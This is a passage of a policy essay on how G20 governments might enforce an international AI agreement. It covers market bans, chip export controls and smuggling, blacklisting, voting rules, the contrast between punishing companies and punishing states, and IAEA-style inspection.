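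**Market access** matters most to companies that earn much of their revenue abroad. The EU could exclude a model from its market without any other government's agreement. A country with fewer customers would have less influence, and a ban might hurt it more than the developer. Several G20 members could reduce this problem by banning the model together, as long as none of them then allowed it in for their own benefit.

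Countries that banned a rule-breaker's AI models would also have to expect retaliation. The United States responded to a minimum tax on its companies by threatening higher taxes on foreign investors, and it would probably respond at least as strongly to a ban on its leading AI models. A ban would also be useless against a model that a company or an army uses only internally.

Proposals for an AI agency rely most on restricting **chip supply** as a penalty. An early outline of Belfield's plan, the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), would let only countries with a verifiable commitment to safe practices accumulate large amounts of compute. Read literally, this rule would also apply to the United States. But import restrictions would have little effect there, because the United States designs most of the chips itself. It still depends on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking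 machines from the Netherlands, so in theory they could cut it off, but this is very unlikely because both rely on American military support.

Threatening to withhold chips would do little to deter China, because the United States already withholds many of them and China does not expect to receive them. Governments could instead offer to relax export controls in return for inspections, much as the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran sanctions relief in return for access. China would want assurance that a later US president could not reverse the offer, which would be hard to promise after the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018.

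Smuggling weakens the penalty further. According to Gomes, the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in the earlier example would need only about 3,200 chips after two years.

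**Public listing** costs the least to set up. Brookings points out that the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist made its standards compulsory in practice, and calls for comparable enforcement for AI. But banks avoid blacklisted countries because regulators could punish them for handling criminal money. A list of countries with poor AI oversight would need similar pressure, such as insurers charging more to cover data centres in those countries or public agencies refusing to buy models from them. Without it, a listed government would suffer little more than bad publicity.

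G20 members would also have to decide who determines whether a violation has occurred. If the decision needs consensus, the accused member can block it. Members could copy the snapback and agree in advance that a penalty will follow an inspector's finding unless a large majority votes to stop it. This would prevent a single member from blocking the penalty, but a major power could still refuse to accept the result, as Russia and China have done over Iran.

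### Why companies are easier to punish than states

If a company breaks the rules, a government can usually search its offices, question its staff, freeze its money and take its managers to court. The company has no veto or army, and punishing it need not cause a diplomatic crisis. Its employees may also report it, especially if the law protects them, and its customers can move to a competitor.

A state that breaks the rules controls the police and courts that would otherwise investigate. It can refuse visas to inspectors and classify the evidence as secret. Other governments can punish it only from outside, usually with some harm to themselves, and they have to consider what else they need from it. The United States and China each trade so much with the other G20 members that any serious penalty would also hurt the countries imposing it.

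The rules could make governments responsible for their own companies. If a developer hid a large training run, its government would have a fixed period to investigate, stop the run and report what it had done. The other members would treat the case as a violation by the state only if the government failed to act. Most cases would then stay between a government and its own company, where penalties work best. A government that had not known about the run could also cooperate without admitting guilt.

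The distinction between violations by companies and violations by countries is less useful when a developer works closely with its government. A military contractor may break the rules on official orders, and a government may protect a company it considers essential to national security. Foreign governments might then suspect that a small fine was only for show. They would need to see the evidence behind the fine, or at least have inspectors they trust examine it.

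### Inspection without strong penalties

Inspection can still be useful when penalties are weak, because many governments want to prove that they are complying. In 1993, South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. IAEA inspectors examined its records and sites and found no sign that it had kept anything back. South Africa opened its files voluntarily because it wanted other countries to believe it, and inspectors could make its claim more credible than its own statements could.

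The same could be true of AI. If the United States and China both preferred to delay a dangerous kind of training run, each would need to know that the other was waiting. Inspectors could confirm this, and the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed its work. That penalty would need no court or sanctions committee, and neither country could veto it. It would work only if inspectors found the violation before the cheater had gained too much, so fast detection would matter more than large fines.

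Inspectors' findings also help governments that decide to act alone. A country that wants to restrict imports of a model, or persuade its allies to do so, has a stronger case if the evidence comes from a body that does not work for a rival. The evidence can also remain useful for years. The IAEA kept its questions about Syria open for well over a decade, so it knew what to ask when a new government was willing to answer.

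Wasil argues that nobody should expect compliance to stay constant, since agreements strengthen and weaken with political leadership. In his view, an agreement should aim to give researchers time to make advanced AI safe, rather than to stop it for good. By that standard, an agreement that collapsed after ten years could still have been worth signing, depending on what researchers had learned by then and whether anyone had prepared for the collapse.

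Even if their trade secrets were safe, governments would still have reason to fear inspectors, because after the strikes on Iran a list of a country's most important data centres could look like a list of targets. Satellites can already find most of the large ones, but a register would also record which sites train the most advanced models, and a government that expected a war might prefer to keep that secret.
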